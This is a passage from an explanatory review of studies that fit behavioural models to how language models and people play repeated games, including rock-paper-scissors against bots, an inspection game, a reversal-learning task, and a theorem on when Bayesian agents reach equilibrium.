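L = exp[(1/n) · Σ log P(a(t))]

where P(a(t)) is the probability the model gave to the player's actual move in round t, and n is the number of moves. Equilibrium play gives every move a probability of 1/3, so its score is always 1/3. The scores are lower than accuracy figures for the same predictions would be. Suppose a model gives its favoured move a probability of 0.78 in every round, splits the rest evenly and is right 78 percent of the time. Its normalised likelihood is only 0.507.

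Basic EWA keeps one attraction for each move, so it can't learn a rule such as "after playing rock and losing, switch to paper". Wang and colleagues extended it by keeping separate attractions for every possible history of the last two rounds. Each round has nine possible pairs of moves, so there are 9 × 9 = 81 histories. They call the result contextual sophisticated EWA, or CS-EWA. It works as follows:

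1. After each round, it updates the player's attractions for the history in which the player chose. A second table does the same for the opponent.
2. It forecasts the opponent's next move by mixing two possibilities. In one, the opponent follows its own attractions. In the other, the opponent anticipates the player's habits and responds to them.
3. It mixes the player's own attractions with a response to that forecast, and turns the result into probabilities.

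The other baseline was a recurrent neural network, which reads the rounds in order and updates an internal memory after each one. It can learn many kinds of pattern, but its fitted weights are hard to interpret.

Every method predicted people and all four language models much better than equilibrium did. The automatically written programs also beat CS-EWA in every case. They matched the neural network on people and GPT OSS 120B, and beat it on the two Gemini models and GPT 5.1.

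CS-EWA may have done worse partly because it splits its experience across 81 histories. If all of them came up equally often, each would occur fewer than four times in a 300-round game, leaving little chance to learn what to do after any of them. Its longer memory could represent bot 7's rule, but none of the players learned to beat that bot, so being able to represent the rule would not help much in predicting the players.

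Wang and colleagues attribute the network's weaker results to overfitting, meaning it learned accidental features of the games used to fit it. The network was also small, with one or two recurrent layers of 8 or 16 units each, so it carried at most 32 numbers from one round to the next. The program for Gemini 2.5 Pro carries 38, and the one for GPT 5.1 carries 57. A larger network might have done better, so the result doesn't show that programs predict play better than neural networks in general.

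### Searching for a program

The search used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly edits code to improve the code's score. Each program takes the latest moves and payoff, updates its memory of the game and gives a probability for each possible next move. The first program played the equilibrium strategy. In each step, Gemini 2.5 Flash received an existing program, some earlier programs and their scores, and proposed changes. A separate procedure then fitted the new program's parameters. Each program could have at most ten parameters, the same number as CS-EWA.

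The search scored programs on simplicity as well as fit. Wang and colleagues measured complexity by Halstead effort, a software-engineering estimate of how hard code is to write and understand. An operator is a symbol such as = or +, and an operand is something it acts on, such as a variable. With η₁ different operators, η₂ different operands, and N₁ and N₂ uses of each in total, the effort is

E = (η₁/2) · (N₂/η₂) · (N₁ + N₂) · log₂(η₁ + η₂)

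For example, the line a = b + c has an effort of 11.6. Adding b once more, to give a = b + c + b, raises the effort to 21.7.

A more complicated program can usually fit the data a little better. The researchers therefore kept only the programs that no other program beat on fit or simplicity without doing worse on the other. From these, they selected the simplest program for each set of players whose likelihood on held-out games was within 0.005 of the best.

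They used half the games for the search and held out the other half for evaluation. They refitted each program's parameters on part of the held-out games and tested it on the rest. But the same fifteen bots appear in both halves, so the test provides little evidence about how well the programs would predict play against a new opponent.

Xie, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Human Strategic Behavior Modeling via Large Language Models*, also report that models found by automated search predicted behaviour better than leading hand-made ones in repeated rock-paper-scissors, a bargaining game and simulated auctions. Automated search may therefore be useful beyond Wang and colleagues' experiment, even if the particular programs it finds are not.

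### How different the players were

Wang and colleagues also fitted each selected program to the other players' moves. The parameters can change, so this tests whether a program's structure suits another player. *Strategic Thinking in LLMs vs. Humans*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of the study, gives the scores for predicting Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last column shows each program's improvement over equilibrium as a share of the best program's improvement.

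| Program developed for | Likelihood of Gemini 2.5 Pro's moves | Share of the improvement, % |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.507 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.507 | 100 |
| GPT 5.1 | 0.506 | 99 |
| People | 0.476 | 82 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 0.403 | 40 |
| None (equilibrium) | 0.333 | 0 |

The programs for the three stronger models were almost interchangeable, even though the models came from two companies. The human program was worse at predicting the models, and the models' programs were worse at predicting people. Both differences are statistically clear. People and the models still have a lot in common, since a program designed around human play captured about four fifths of what the best program could predict about Gemini 2.5 Pro.

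### Inside the Gemini 2.5 Pro program

The program for Gemini 2.5 Pro gives each possible move a score and turns the scores into probabilities by softmax. Write m for the model's last move and o for the opponent's last move. The score of move a is

score(a) = β₁Q(a | m, o) + β₂ Σ T(o′ | o) · u(a, o′) + bias(a), summed over the opponent's possible next moves o′

Q is a table of values for each combination of last moves, like the table used in Q-learning. It has 27 entries because m, o and a each have three options.

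T is the opponent model. Its nine entries estimate how often the opponent follows each of the three moves with each of the three. The sum is the expected payoff of playing move a under that estimate. This is fictitious play, except that it uses only what the opponent has done after the same previous move.

The change matters against bot 1, which usually plays rock, paper and scissors in turn. In the long run, the bot plays all three equally often, so ordinary fictitious play can't exploit it. The nine-entry table shows that the bot follows rock with paper about 90 percent of the time, so scissors is the best move after the bot plays rock. If the bot splits its remaining moves evenly between rock and scissors, playing scissors then earns about 2.65 points a round instead of 0.67.

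The bias term adds one fixed amount to the model's last move, another to the move that beats it, and a third to the move that beats the opponent's last move. The program therefore includes inertia and a one-round best response as well as reinforcement learning. Each of the three simple predictors describes part of Gemini 2.5 Pro's behaviour, and the fitted parameters set how much weight each part gets.

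### What the programs for people and models share

The other programs use similar parts, with some differences:

| Program | Entries in value table | Entries in opponent model | Learns from payoffs of moves not chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27 | 3 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 9 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 9 | Yes |
| GPT 5.1 | 27 | 27 | Yes |
| GPT OSS 120B | 3 | 3 | Yes |

An opponent model with three entries tracks only how often the opponent has played each move. The 27-entry model for GPT 5.1 uses the opponent's last two moves. Wang and colleagues conclude that the three stronger language models won more often than people because they kept more detailed models of their opponents.

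Another possible explanation is in the last column. The human program learns only from the payoff it received, like EWA with δ = 0, while the programs for the three stronger models also update the values of moves they didn't play. Each round gives them information about all three moves instead of one, which would make them learn faster, and speed was the main difference in the win rates. Updating the unplayed moves also makes the value table a kind of opponent model, because the payoff a move would have earned depends on what the opponent played.

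The stronger models had their clearest advantage against bots 5 and 6, but those results don't show which explanation is right. These bots choose their next move based on the last result, which none of the opponent models record. The 27-entry value table can represent these rules, including the one in the human program. But a bot that keeps losing cycles through the three moves in a fixed order, which a nine-entry opponent model can follow. Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by removing one part of the program at a time and refitting the rest.

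The human program also describes an average. Most people played only one game, so Wang and colleagues fitted a single set of parameters to everyone. If some people worked out the bot's rule and others kept guessing, the average could look like one player with a crude opponent model. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that expert players would probably reason in more sophisticated ways.

None of the programs accounts for the possibility that the opponent is modelling the player. This fits the poor results against the adaptive bots, which do model the player.

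Wang and colleagues treat the programs as hypotheses about how the players choose, supported by how well the programs predict the players' moves. They don't claim to have found the actual process inside a language model. Two checks give the hypotheses some support. Most of the well-fitting programs for people and Gemini 2.5 Pro contained an opponent model, and nearly all contained a value table, so the selected programs were not unusual in having these parts. But Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all the programs, and it was prompted to model human behaviour and draw on the scientific literature. It would probably have proposed these familiar ideas often, whatever the data looked like.

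For the other check, Wang and colleagues multiplied the payoffs by ten. The Gemini 2.5 Flash program then predicted that model's moves with a likelihood of 0.462, compared with 0.491 for the original games. The program itself may have caused some of this modest decline, because its code converts payoffs using the original scale. They leave tests on other games to future work.

### Why inertia is a small part of the answer

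Wang and colleagues list a tendency to repeat the last move in four of the five programs, all except GPT 5.1's, but the printed code supports it less than this count suggests. In the Gemini 2.5 Flash program, the bias can only make repetition less likely. In the Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT OSS 120B programs, the fitted weight could be positive or negative, and a negative weight would also favour switching. The GPT OSS 120B weight applies to a running record of the model's past moves, like the choice kernel described by Wilson and Collins.

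Strict inertia was not one of the baselines, so the study doesn't show how much the other predictors improve on it. For a player who had fully understood one of the first six bots, we calculate that strict inertia would be right in at most 5 percent of rounds if the bots' lapses are split evenly. Bot 1, for example, usually plays rock, paper, scissors, rock, and the winning replies are paper, scissors, rock, paper, so the player has to change moves nearly every round. The same is true against bots 2 to 6.

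A different rule predicts that the same player will change again in the same direction, so that a switch from paper to scissors is followed by one from scissors to rock. This rule would be right in at least 81 percent of rounds against each of the six bots, using only the player's last two moves, with no payoffs or opponent model. Much of the predictability of a successful player in this experiment may therefore come from the regularity of the bots. A program could predict such a player well without describing how the player found the pattern.

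Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, a player who repeats the same move in rock-paper-scissors gives up most of the available points. How well inertia works therefore depends on what the opponent rewards, even if the player and the learning process stay the same.

### Replaying games from the true history

Wang and colleagues also checked whether the programs reproduced the players' win rates. For each round of a recorded game, they gave the program the true history, drew a move from its predicted probabilities and scored it against the bot's actual move. The resulting win rates were close to the real ones, especially against the fixed-rule bots, but were less reliable against the adaptive bots and for GPT OSS 120B.

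This is still one-step prediction. A free-running test would be fairly easy with these bots because their rules are known. Each fitted program could play all 300 rounds itself, and the researchers could compare its win rate over time with the original player's.

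## Language models in an inspection game

In the 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors, the fitted programs always predicted from the true history of play. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) also had their fitted models play from their own simulated moves, and compared the results with how people and language models had played. For two of the language models, the rule that best predicted their moves played completely differently from them when it relied on its own simulated moves.

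### The game and its players

In the inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee earns 50 points for working when the employer inspects or shirking when the employer does not, and nothing otherwise. The employer scores in the rounds where the employee does not, so each side gains by being hard to predict. An employee who chooses by tossing a fair coin averages 25 points a round against any employer.

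Everyone in the experiment played the employee for 150 rounds. The employer was a program that tracked how often the employee worked and inspected more when the employee worked less. It also accounted for how its own moves affected the employee's expectations, and added some randomness. The 67 human players believed they faced a person.

The researchers tested four language models in August and September 2025: Gemini 2.0 Flash (early 2025), GPT-4.1 (April 2025), GPT-5 (August 2025) and DeepSeek's chat model. They ran 49 or 50 games per condition, and 100 for GPT-5. They identify the DeepSeek model only as "deepseek-chat", which does not specify a version.

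Before each choice, the model received the payoffs and the last ten rounds. The standard prompt required only a choice. A second prompt, which led GPT-4 to take turns in Battle of the Sexes, also required the model to predict the employer's move first. GPT-5 had only the standard prompt because it already reasons before answering.

All the models except GPT-5 ran at a temperature of 0, so they gave their most probable answer nearly every time. This setting can turn a slight preference for shirking into constant shirking. It also makes the 50 agents in a group nearly identical, so they provide much less information than 50 different people would.

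### Four models of the employee

Sohail and colleagues fitted four models to each group's choices:

- **No learning.** Each player works with a fixed probability in every round. The paper calls this model "mixed equilibrium", but it estimates the probability from the player's moves.
- **Reinforcement learning.** The player learns only from past payoffs.
- **Fictitious play.** The player estimates p, the probability that the employer will not inspect, and tends to work when p is below one half.
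- **Influence play.** The player does the same, but also anticipates how the employer will react to the player's own last move.

This version of fictitious play gives recent rounds more weight. Let x be 1 if the employer did not inspect and 0 if it did. After each round,

p ← p + η(x − p)

Influence play adds a term:

p ← p + η(x − p) + κ(y − q)

Here y is 1 if the player worked and 0 if the player shirked, and q is an estimate, calculated from p, of how often the employer expects work. The weight κ sets how much the player takes the employer's reaction into account. When κ = 0, the model is fictitious play.

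Suppose p = 0.5, so that the paper's formula gives q = 0.2, and let η = 0.3 and κ = 0.1. If the employer does not inspect, fictitious play raises p to 0.65 whether the player worked or shirked. Influence play raises it to 0.73 if the player worked, because an employer who has just seen work has less reason to inspect, and to 0.63 if the player shirked. Working therefore makes shirking more attractive in the next round. *Preserved higher-order mentalising during strategic interactions after medial prefrontal cortex damage* (Hsieh, Konovalov and colleagues, 2026) uses the same game and employer program, and treats alternating between working and shirking as a marker of influence play.

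### Which model predicted the moves best

Sohail and colleagues compared the models by estimating how well each would predict moves left out of the fitting. The table gives the best-scoring model's lead over the no-learning model in log-likelihood, with the standard error in brackets. For the last column, we converted the scores to normalised likelihood, counting 149 rounds per player. A coin toss would score 0.50 on this measure.

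| Group | Points per round | Best-fitting model | Lead over no learning | Normalised likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.3 | Influence play | 60 (26) | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Influence play | 1,153 (40) | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | Reinforcement learning | 148 (29) | 0.84 |
| GPT-4.1, prediction first | 27.8 | Influence play | 721 (34) | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | Reinforcement learning | 100 (25) | 0.95 |
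| DeepSeek, prediction first | 25.1 | Fictitious play | 2,307 (48) | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | No learning | – | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, prediction first | 22.4 | Influence play | 1,270 (51) | 0.69 |

The prediction step raised earnings for all three language models that had it, and in each case a behavioural model that includes beliefs about the employer became the best fit. But the paper describes the agent as using its prediction to select the matching rational choice. If the agent was prompted to respond to its prediction, the prompt imposed much of the structure that fictitious play and influence play assume.

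Gemini 2.0 Flash earned 8 points a round more when it predicted the employer's move than when it didn't, even though its predictions were less accurate than a coin toss. Its play without predictions had been very easy to exploit.

The evidence that people used influence play is fairly weak. Influence play's lead over no learning is only a little more than twice the standard error. Hsieh and colleagues also found that it fit their 122 participants only slightly better than the other learning models, when the models accounted for response times as well as choices. The average Bayesian information criterion, where lower is better, was 306.3 for influence play, 307.4 for reinforcement learning and 308.4 for fictitious play.

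### What the winning models did on their own

For each group, Sohail and colleagues ran the winning model freely through 2,000 simulated sets of games. They counted a feature as reproduced if more than 97.5 percent of the simulated group averages fell within 5 percentage points of the real one. Each cell below gives the real figure, then the simulated average.

| Group and winning model | Rounds worked, % | Rounds with a switch, % | Rounds that earned points, % |
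|---|---|---|---|
| People, influence play | 33.6 / 35.2 | 45.5 / 47.9 | 54.5 / 52.4 |
| GPT-5, influence play | 34.3 / 32.4 | 53.1 / 42.6 | 53.3 / 51.6 |
| GPT-4.1, reinforcement learning | 4.8 / 59.1 | 4.4 / 9.1 | 37.1 / 51.8 |
| GPT-4.1 with prediction, influence play | 46.6 / 43.6 | 69.6 / 68.7 | 55.6 / 52.1 |
| DeepSeek, reinforcement learning | 1.4 / 66.2 | 0.4 / 6.6 | 35.9 / 54.2 |
| DeepSeek with prediction, fictitious play | 39.6 / 34.2 | 39.3 / 39.6 | 50.2 / 53.0 |
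| Gemini with prediction, influence play | 23.4 / 26.1 | 22.3 / 29.2 | 44.8 / 46.5 |

Reinforcement learning was the best predictor of DeepSeek's next move, but when it played the game on its own, it played "work" in 66 percent of rounds, while DeepSeek had done so in 1.4 percent. It failed in much the same way for GPT-4.1. These two groups had the highest normalised likelihoods for single moves, 0.95 and 0.84, but the fitted models reproduced their games least accurately.

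The likely reason is that DeepSeek almost never worked. Given the true history, the reinforcement model had few payoffs from working to learn from, so it kept predicting shirking. When the model ran without that history, its simulated players occasionally worked. DeepSeek's earnings imply that the employer inspected in about 64 percent of rounds, so working would often have paid off. The simulated players gradually worked more, which DeepSeek never did.

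The simulated payoffs suggest that the employer's moves came from the recorded games. If the employer inspects in 64 percent of rounds regardless of what the player does, a player who works in 66 percent of rounds earns points in about 54.5 percent of them, almost exactly the simulated figure. The real employer program would have largely stopped inspecting a player who worked that often, and the reinforcement model would probably have gone back to shirking more. The simulations are also a limited test of influence play, which is meant to change the employer's next move, because recorded moves cannot change.

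The no-learning model would probably have reproduced DeepSeek's play much better than the winning model did. A player who randomly chooses to work in 1.4 percent of rounds would switch actions in at most 2.8 percent and earn points in about 36 percent, so all three averages are close to DeepSeek's. Sohail and colleagues did not report this comparison because they simulated only the winning models.

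Influence play passed on all three features for people and for GPT-4.1 with the prediction step, but the GPT-4.1 result is more informative because a fixed working rate can't explain how often those agents switched. If every person had worked at random in 33.6 percent of rounds, people would have switched in about 45 percent, which is also close to the real figure. The same calculation for GPT-4.1 with the prediction step gives 50 percent, but the agents switched in 70 percent and influence play in 69 percent. For GPT-5, influence play missed the switch rate by about ten points.

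### The missing inertia baseline

None of the four models includes inertia, but the accuracy of predicting that a player will repeat its last action is one minus the switch rate. We calculated the following accuracies ourselves and list them alongside those of a rule that always predicts shirking.

| Group | Inertia, % correct | Always shirk, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 99.6 | 98.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 95.2 |
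| Gemini 2.0 Flash, prediction first | 77.7 | 76.6 |
| DeepSeek, prediction first | 60.7 | 60.4 |
| People | 54.5 | 66.4 |
| GPT-5 | 46.9 | 65.7 |
| GPT-4.1, prediction first | 30.4 | 53.4 |

Inertia, the rule that a player repeats its last action, predicted GPT-4.1's choices with 96 percent accuracy. When the prompt asked the model to make a prediction before acting, that accuracy fell to 30 percent. A rule that always predicts a switch would then have been right 70 percent of the time, so in this game one added step in the prompt changed which of the two rules worked better.

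DeepSeek's 50 games contain only about 30 switches in total, which is very little evidence for choosing between accounts of why it switched.

Leaving out inertia probably changed which model scored best for DeepSeek. An inertia model assumes that every agent repeats its last move with the same probability, set here to the observed rate. We estimate that it would score about 390 to 460 for DeepSeek on the paper's scale, where lower is better, depending on whether the first round counts. Reinforcement learning scored 708 and no learning about 907. For GPT-4.1, inertia would score about 2,690 without the first round, slightly worse than reinforcement learning at 2,557 but better than no learning at about 2,852.

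So reinforcement learning may have performed best for DeepSeek because, of the models compared, it could best reproduce repeated choices. That result is not good evidence that DeepSeek was learning from its payoffs. Sohail and colleagues describe the choices of these two groups as rigid. By contrast, the program that Wang and colleagues found for Gemini 2.5 Pro in the 300-round games had a separate term for repetition.

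Adding inertia alone wouldn't reproduce DeepSeek's behaviour. An agent that opens by shirking and then repeats its previous move with 99.6 percent probability will eventually switch to working and tend to keep working. Over 150 rounds, it would work about 21 percent of the time on average, far above DeepSeek's 1.4 percent. A better model would need to make the agent less likely to repeat working than to repeat shirking.

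### Rock-paper-scissors against three depths of reasoning

Sohail and colleagues' second task tested whether players could adjust to opponents of different sophistication. The task came from *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization* (Buergi, Aydogan and colleagues, 2026), in which people played versions of rock-paper-scissors against programs at three levels. A level-0 program tends to repeat the moves it has made most often recently. A level-1 program plays the winning reply to a level-0 player, and a level-2 program plays the winning reply to a level-1 player. The best strategy is always to reason one level deeper than the opponent.

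People, GPT-5 and DeepSeek played 40 rounds against opponents at each level of sophistication, though each language-model agent met only one opponent. A win added one point and a loss subtracted one. GPT-5 scored highest at every level and was the only group whose score rose with the opponent's level, by about 0.06 points a round per level. The score fell by about 0.03 per level for people and 0.23 for DeepSeek. Asking DeepSeek for a prediction before it played halved its decline but did not change its average score.

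CHASE, a model developed by Buergi and colleagues, fitted both people and DeepSeek best. A CHASE player updates its beliefs about the opponent's level of reasoning and responds accordingly. With the prediction step, however, fictitious play fitted DeepSeek best. For GPT-5, a model related to CHASE scored best, with a simpler way of updating its confidence in each level. CHASE fitted GPT-5's choices equally well but scored worse because it has more parameters.

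All the deeper levels in CHASE build on a level-0 player who repeats frequent moves, so this comparison already included a form of inertia. Players whose fitted beliefs more often matched the opponent's level did not score significantly higher in any group after correction for the number of tests.

### Staying after wins and after losses

The strong repetition in DeepSeek's play may not be specific to the inspection game. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, found a similar pattern in newer models on a task with no opponent. They tested DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, all from December 2025.

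In each of 250 rounds, the model chose one of two planets and won or lost 100 coins. At first, choosing one planet won 80 percent of the time and choosing the other won 20 percent. These odds later reversed or became 50 percent for both planets. The odds changed once the model had chosen the target planet in at least 7 of its last 10 choices, or after 16 rounds if it had not. The three sets of odds followed a fixed order under the fixed schedule, while the next set was drawn at random under the random schedule. The prompt included the history of choices and results and a warning that the better planet might change several times. Each model played 200 games per schedule.

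All three models repeated a winning choice more than 93 percent of the time. The table shows what they did after losses and after the better planet changed, with figures for the fixed schedule first, then the random one. The human figures come from earlier data and are only a rough reference.

| Player | Switched after a loss, % | Rounds spent on the old best planet | Expected coins lost after a change | Wins out of 250 |
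|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.5 / 3.8 | 19.6 / 27.4 | 812 / 460 | 84 / 118 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.5 / 21.0 | 7.2 / 10.1 | 403 / 317 | 126 / 136 |
| GPT-5.2 | 24.1 / 20.9 | 7.3 / 10.9 | 459 / 369 | 120 / 131 |
| People | 49.5 | 2.9 | 354 | 137 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 clearly switched too little. It is less clear whether the other two models did, because players lose one round in five even on the better planet, and leaving it after every loss would be a mistake. Under the random schedule, Gemini 3 Flash switched after losses less than half as often as people did, but it won almost as many rounds and lost fewer expected coins after a change. The count of rounds on the old planet also needs careful interpretation. Each set of odds lasts at most 16 rounds, but DeepSeek's averages are higher than that, so the count must continue into later periods, when the old planet could be the better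 choice again.

We calculate from these figures that inertia would correctly predict at least about 84 percent of rounds for every model and schedule, as long as the odds stayed the same. Win-stay, lose-shift would correctly predict at most about 64 percent. The models followed that rule closely after wins, but after losses they mostly repeated their choice instead of switching.

Some of this persistence can come from the prompt. *Prompt Carefully! ChatGPT Displays Rule-Based Insensitivity to Contingencies* describes a test in which GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash chose between two opponents, and the better choice changed after 40 rounds. In conditions where the prompt had described the initially better choice as a weak player, all four models responded too little to the change, and GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast responded least.

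Wang, Ward and Zhang also fitted reinforcement models with separate learning rates for wins and losses. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate for losses was close to zero, about 0.03 in the simpler model, which would mean losses barely changed its estimate of a planet's value. Gemini 3 Flash's rates for wins and losses were both around 0.25, but its choices followed the estimated values very closely. Like the fits for the inspection game, these leave out inertia. Wang, Ward and Zhang warn that inertia could make choices look more strongly tied to value than they are, and that only a direct comparison of models could separate the effect of inertia from that of value.

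## Whether language models best respond to what they believe

The best-response predictor assumes that an agent forms a reasonable belief about what its opponent will do and takes the action with the highest expected payoff under that belief. Models fitted to moves alone can't test these two assumptions separately. When the predictor fails, the agent may have misjudged its opponent, or it may have judged correctly but chosen its action on some other basis.

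### What follows if both assumptions hold

In 1993 the economists Kalai and Lehrer proved that players eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game if they update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and best respond exactly to those beliefs. Bayes' rule shifts probability towards the hypotheses that best predicted the opponent's moves. Language models don't reliably pick the best action, partly because they sample their answers, so *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) extends the result to agents that best respond less exactly.

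A "reasonably reasoning" agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and eventually comes close to best responding to them. For any tolerance ε, after some round, its plan for the rest of the game must have an expected payoff within ε of the highest possible given its beliefs. The agent must also start with a "grain of truth", meaning that its initial beliefs don't rule out anything that can actually happen in the game.

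Kang argues that language models can meet the second requirement by posterior sampling. The agent draws one hypothesis about the opponent's strategy, with a probability equal to its current belief in it, and best responds as if that hypothesis were certain. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, the most this can cost the agent is

D = 1 − Σ p(g)², summed over the hypotheses g

where p(g) is the agent's belief in g. With two hypotheses at 0.9 and 0.1, D is 0.18. At 0.99 and 0.01, it is 0.02. The argument then runs as follows:

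1. As evidence accumulates, the agent's belief concentrates on the opponent's true strategy, or on others that call for the same response. Sampling then costs almost nothing.
2. Because the agent never ruled out the truth, a theorem from 1962 by Blackwell and Dubins implies that its forecasts become accurate along the history that actually occurs.
3. Each player is now nearly best responding to a nearly correct forecast.
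4. Building on work by the economist Thomas Norman, Kang shows that play from then on is close to a Nash equilibrium of the remaining game.

Here an agent's beliefs cover the opponent's whole strategy, including how the opponent reacts to the agent's moves, as in influence play in the inspection game. A best response can therefore be to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Kang proves a weaker result for agents that predict only the opponent's next move and best respond to it, which is that they eventually play an equilibrium of the stage game in each round. In the prisoner's dilemma, that equilibrium is mutual defection. In Battle of the Sexes, both matching outcomes are equilibria, so the weaker result is compatible with GPT-4 taking turns once it predicted the other player's move before choosing its own.

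### Limits of the theorem

The theorem does not establish how quickly play approaches equilibrium, which could take fifty rounds or fifty million. It also does not determine which equilibrium play approaches, and the repeated prisoner's dilemma has many. Even an agent that satisfied every assumption would therefore be hard to predict from the theorem alone.

Kang's theorem also applies only to games in which at least one player could announce an action in advance, let the opponent best respond, and still get at least the lowest payoff the opponent could force on that player. In rock-paper-scissors, any announced move loses. The same is true for both employee and employer in the inspection game, so the theorem covers neither game in the preceding sections.

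The most demanding assumption is probably the one behind step 1, that the opponent's true strategy is in the finite set of hypotheses the agent chooses from. If the opponent is learning too, its strategy includes the way it learns. Kang points out that a fixed learning procedure still counts as a single strategy, because it assigns a move to every history. But the set must then contain that procedure, and a short list of rules like tit-for-tat may not.

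### Simulations in five games

Kang tested the theory with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model from 2026, playing against a copy of itself. Each game lasted at least 200 rounds and then continued with probability 0.75 after each round. Besides the prisoner's dilemma and Battle of the Sexes, there were three games modelled on economic problems: two firms timing their promotions, a helper and a recipient who may shirk, and a seller who chooses quality while a buyer decides whether to buy. The model chose its moves in one of three ways:

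- **Direct.** The model named an action with its reasoning switched off.
- **Prediction first.** It predicted the opponent's next move and then chose.
- **Posterior sampling.** It picked the opponent's likely strategy from a list. The software around it then simulated candidate strategies against that one and selected the highest earner.

The table lists the three methods in that order and gives the percentage of rounds 190 to 200 that met each standard, averaged over 20 games. "Any equilibrium" counts either the stage-game equilibrium or a cooperative pattern. "Named pattern" counts only the cooperative pattern that the prompt described.

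| Game | Any equilibrium | Named pattern | Any equilibrium, payoffs hidden | Named pattern, payoffs hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 78.6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 99.5 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 15 / 72.7 |
| Promotions | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 100 / 70.9 / 100 | 0 / 3.6 / 75.9 |
| Helper and recipient | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 99.5 | 69.1 / 60 / 90.5 | 5 / 4.5 / 79.1 |
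| Seller and buyer | 0 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 94.5 / 100 / 100 | 10 / 5 / 75 |

The first standard is easy to meet, since both mutual defection and mutual cooperation meet it in the prisoner's dilemma. The second standard separates the methods completely, as the theory predicts for agents that look only one move ahead. When the agents had to learn their payoffs from noisy private observations, posterior sampling still did best, but it followed the named pattern in only about three quarters of rounds.

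These results are weaker evidence about the language model than they appear in the table. In the posterior-sampling condition, the surrounding software chose the best response. The model only had to identify the opponent's strategy, and in the named-pattern tests the prompt included what to expect. Kang therefore describes the first of these tests as checking whether an agent can carry out a cooperative plan once it has favourable beliefs. When the same model had the same information but chose its actions directly, it never followed the plan if it knew the payoffs.

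Inertia would be wrong in every round of the promotions pattern, in which the two firms take turns.

### What models believe about an opponent

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, tested the two assumptions on language models. They used Llama 3.1 70B (2024), Qwen3 32B (2025) and gpt-oss 20B (August 2025), mainly because anyone can inspect their internal workings. Besides a card game and a word game, the models played games with two actions per player, A and B, and payoffs drawn at random between 0 and 10. The opponent chose A with the same probability in every round, regardless of earlier moves. The model saw the payoffs and a history of up to 30 rounds, then answered with a single letter. In the belief tests, random policies had generated both players' moves in the history, so the model had not chosen its own earlier moves.

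A belief here is an estimate of how likely the opponent is to play each action. Sobotka and colleagues measured it in two ways. They got the stated belief by asking the model. They got the internal belief from a linear probe, a simple regression trained to predict the opponent's true probabilities from the numbers inside the network just before it answers. They tested the probe on games it was not trained on.

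The internal beliefs were more accurate than the stated ones. But the opponent's strategy is easy to estimate, since the share of A in its past moves comes close to it. A regression on the information in the prompt did almost as well as the probe here, but fell further behind on harder questions, such as finding the game's equilibrium. So the network holds roughly the quantity that fictitious play uses, but this doesn't yet show that the model uses it.

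Sobotka and colleagues also checked whether the beliefs changed as Bayes' rule requires. In one of their prompts, the opponent is one of two types, which play A 28 percent and 63 percent of the time. Seeing an A should multiply the odds of the first type by 0.28/0.63 = 0.44, lowering an even chance to 31 percent. Llama's internal belief moved by about the right amount in early rounds but too little later. By round 10, the correlation between the models' actual updates and the correct ones had fallen to less than half its starting value.

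This matters for the theorem, which assumes that agents always update correctly. An agent whose updates were always too small by the same factor would still identify an opponent of this kind, but it would take longer. If its updates kept shrinking, it might never identify the opponent.

### What they do with the belief

To test the second assumption, Sobotka and colleagues compared each model's expected payoff from its own choice probabilities with its expected payoff from best responding to its internal belief. Best responding would have given a higher expected payoff in about 95 percent of games. A game counts even if the model gave the better action a probability of 0.99, because choosing it with certainty would have yielded slightly more. The figure is therefore not the share of games in which the model chose the wrong action.

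Another of their figures is closer to an error rate. Llama 3.1 70B closed 34.4 percent of the payoff gap between random choice and perfect play. With two actions, this corresponds to a probability of about 67 percent on the better action, if games are weighted by the payoff at stake. The best-response predictor would therefore be only slightly better than a coin toss for this model. Llama could have done much better by acting on its internal belief, which would have brought 96.2 percent of the improvement available from knowing the opponent's strategy exactly. The models also did worse than they would have by acting on their stated beliefs.

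Part of the models' failure to best respond to their beliefs came from a preference for the letter A. They often gave A a probability above 0.9 when it was the best response to their internal belief, but gave B a much lower probability when B was the best response. When the researchers swapped the order of the options, the models still preferred A, even though it was now listed second. None of the simple predictors has a term for this preference, although an experimenter could easily add one.

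The researchers then tried changing the model's belief to see whether its choices would change too. Shifting the network's internal numbers towards a different opponent strategy moved the choices in the expected direction in about 70 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent by chance. Writing the internal belief into the prompt changed the choices more, but it didn't consistently raise payoffs. In the inspection game, predicting the opponent's move before choosing did raise payoffs, but the prompt may have told the models to respond to their own predictions.

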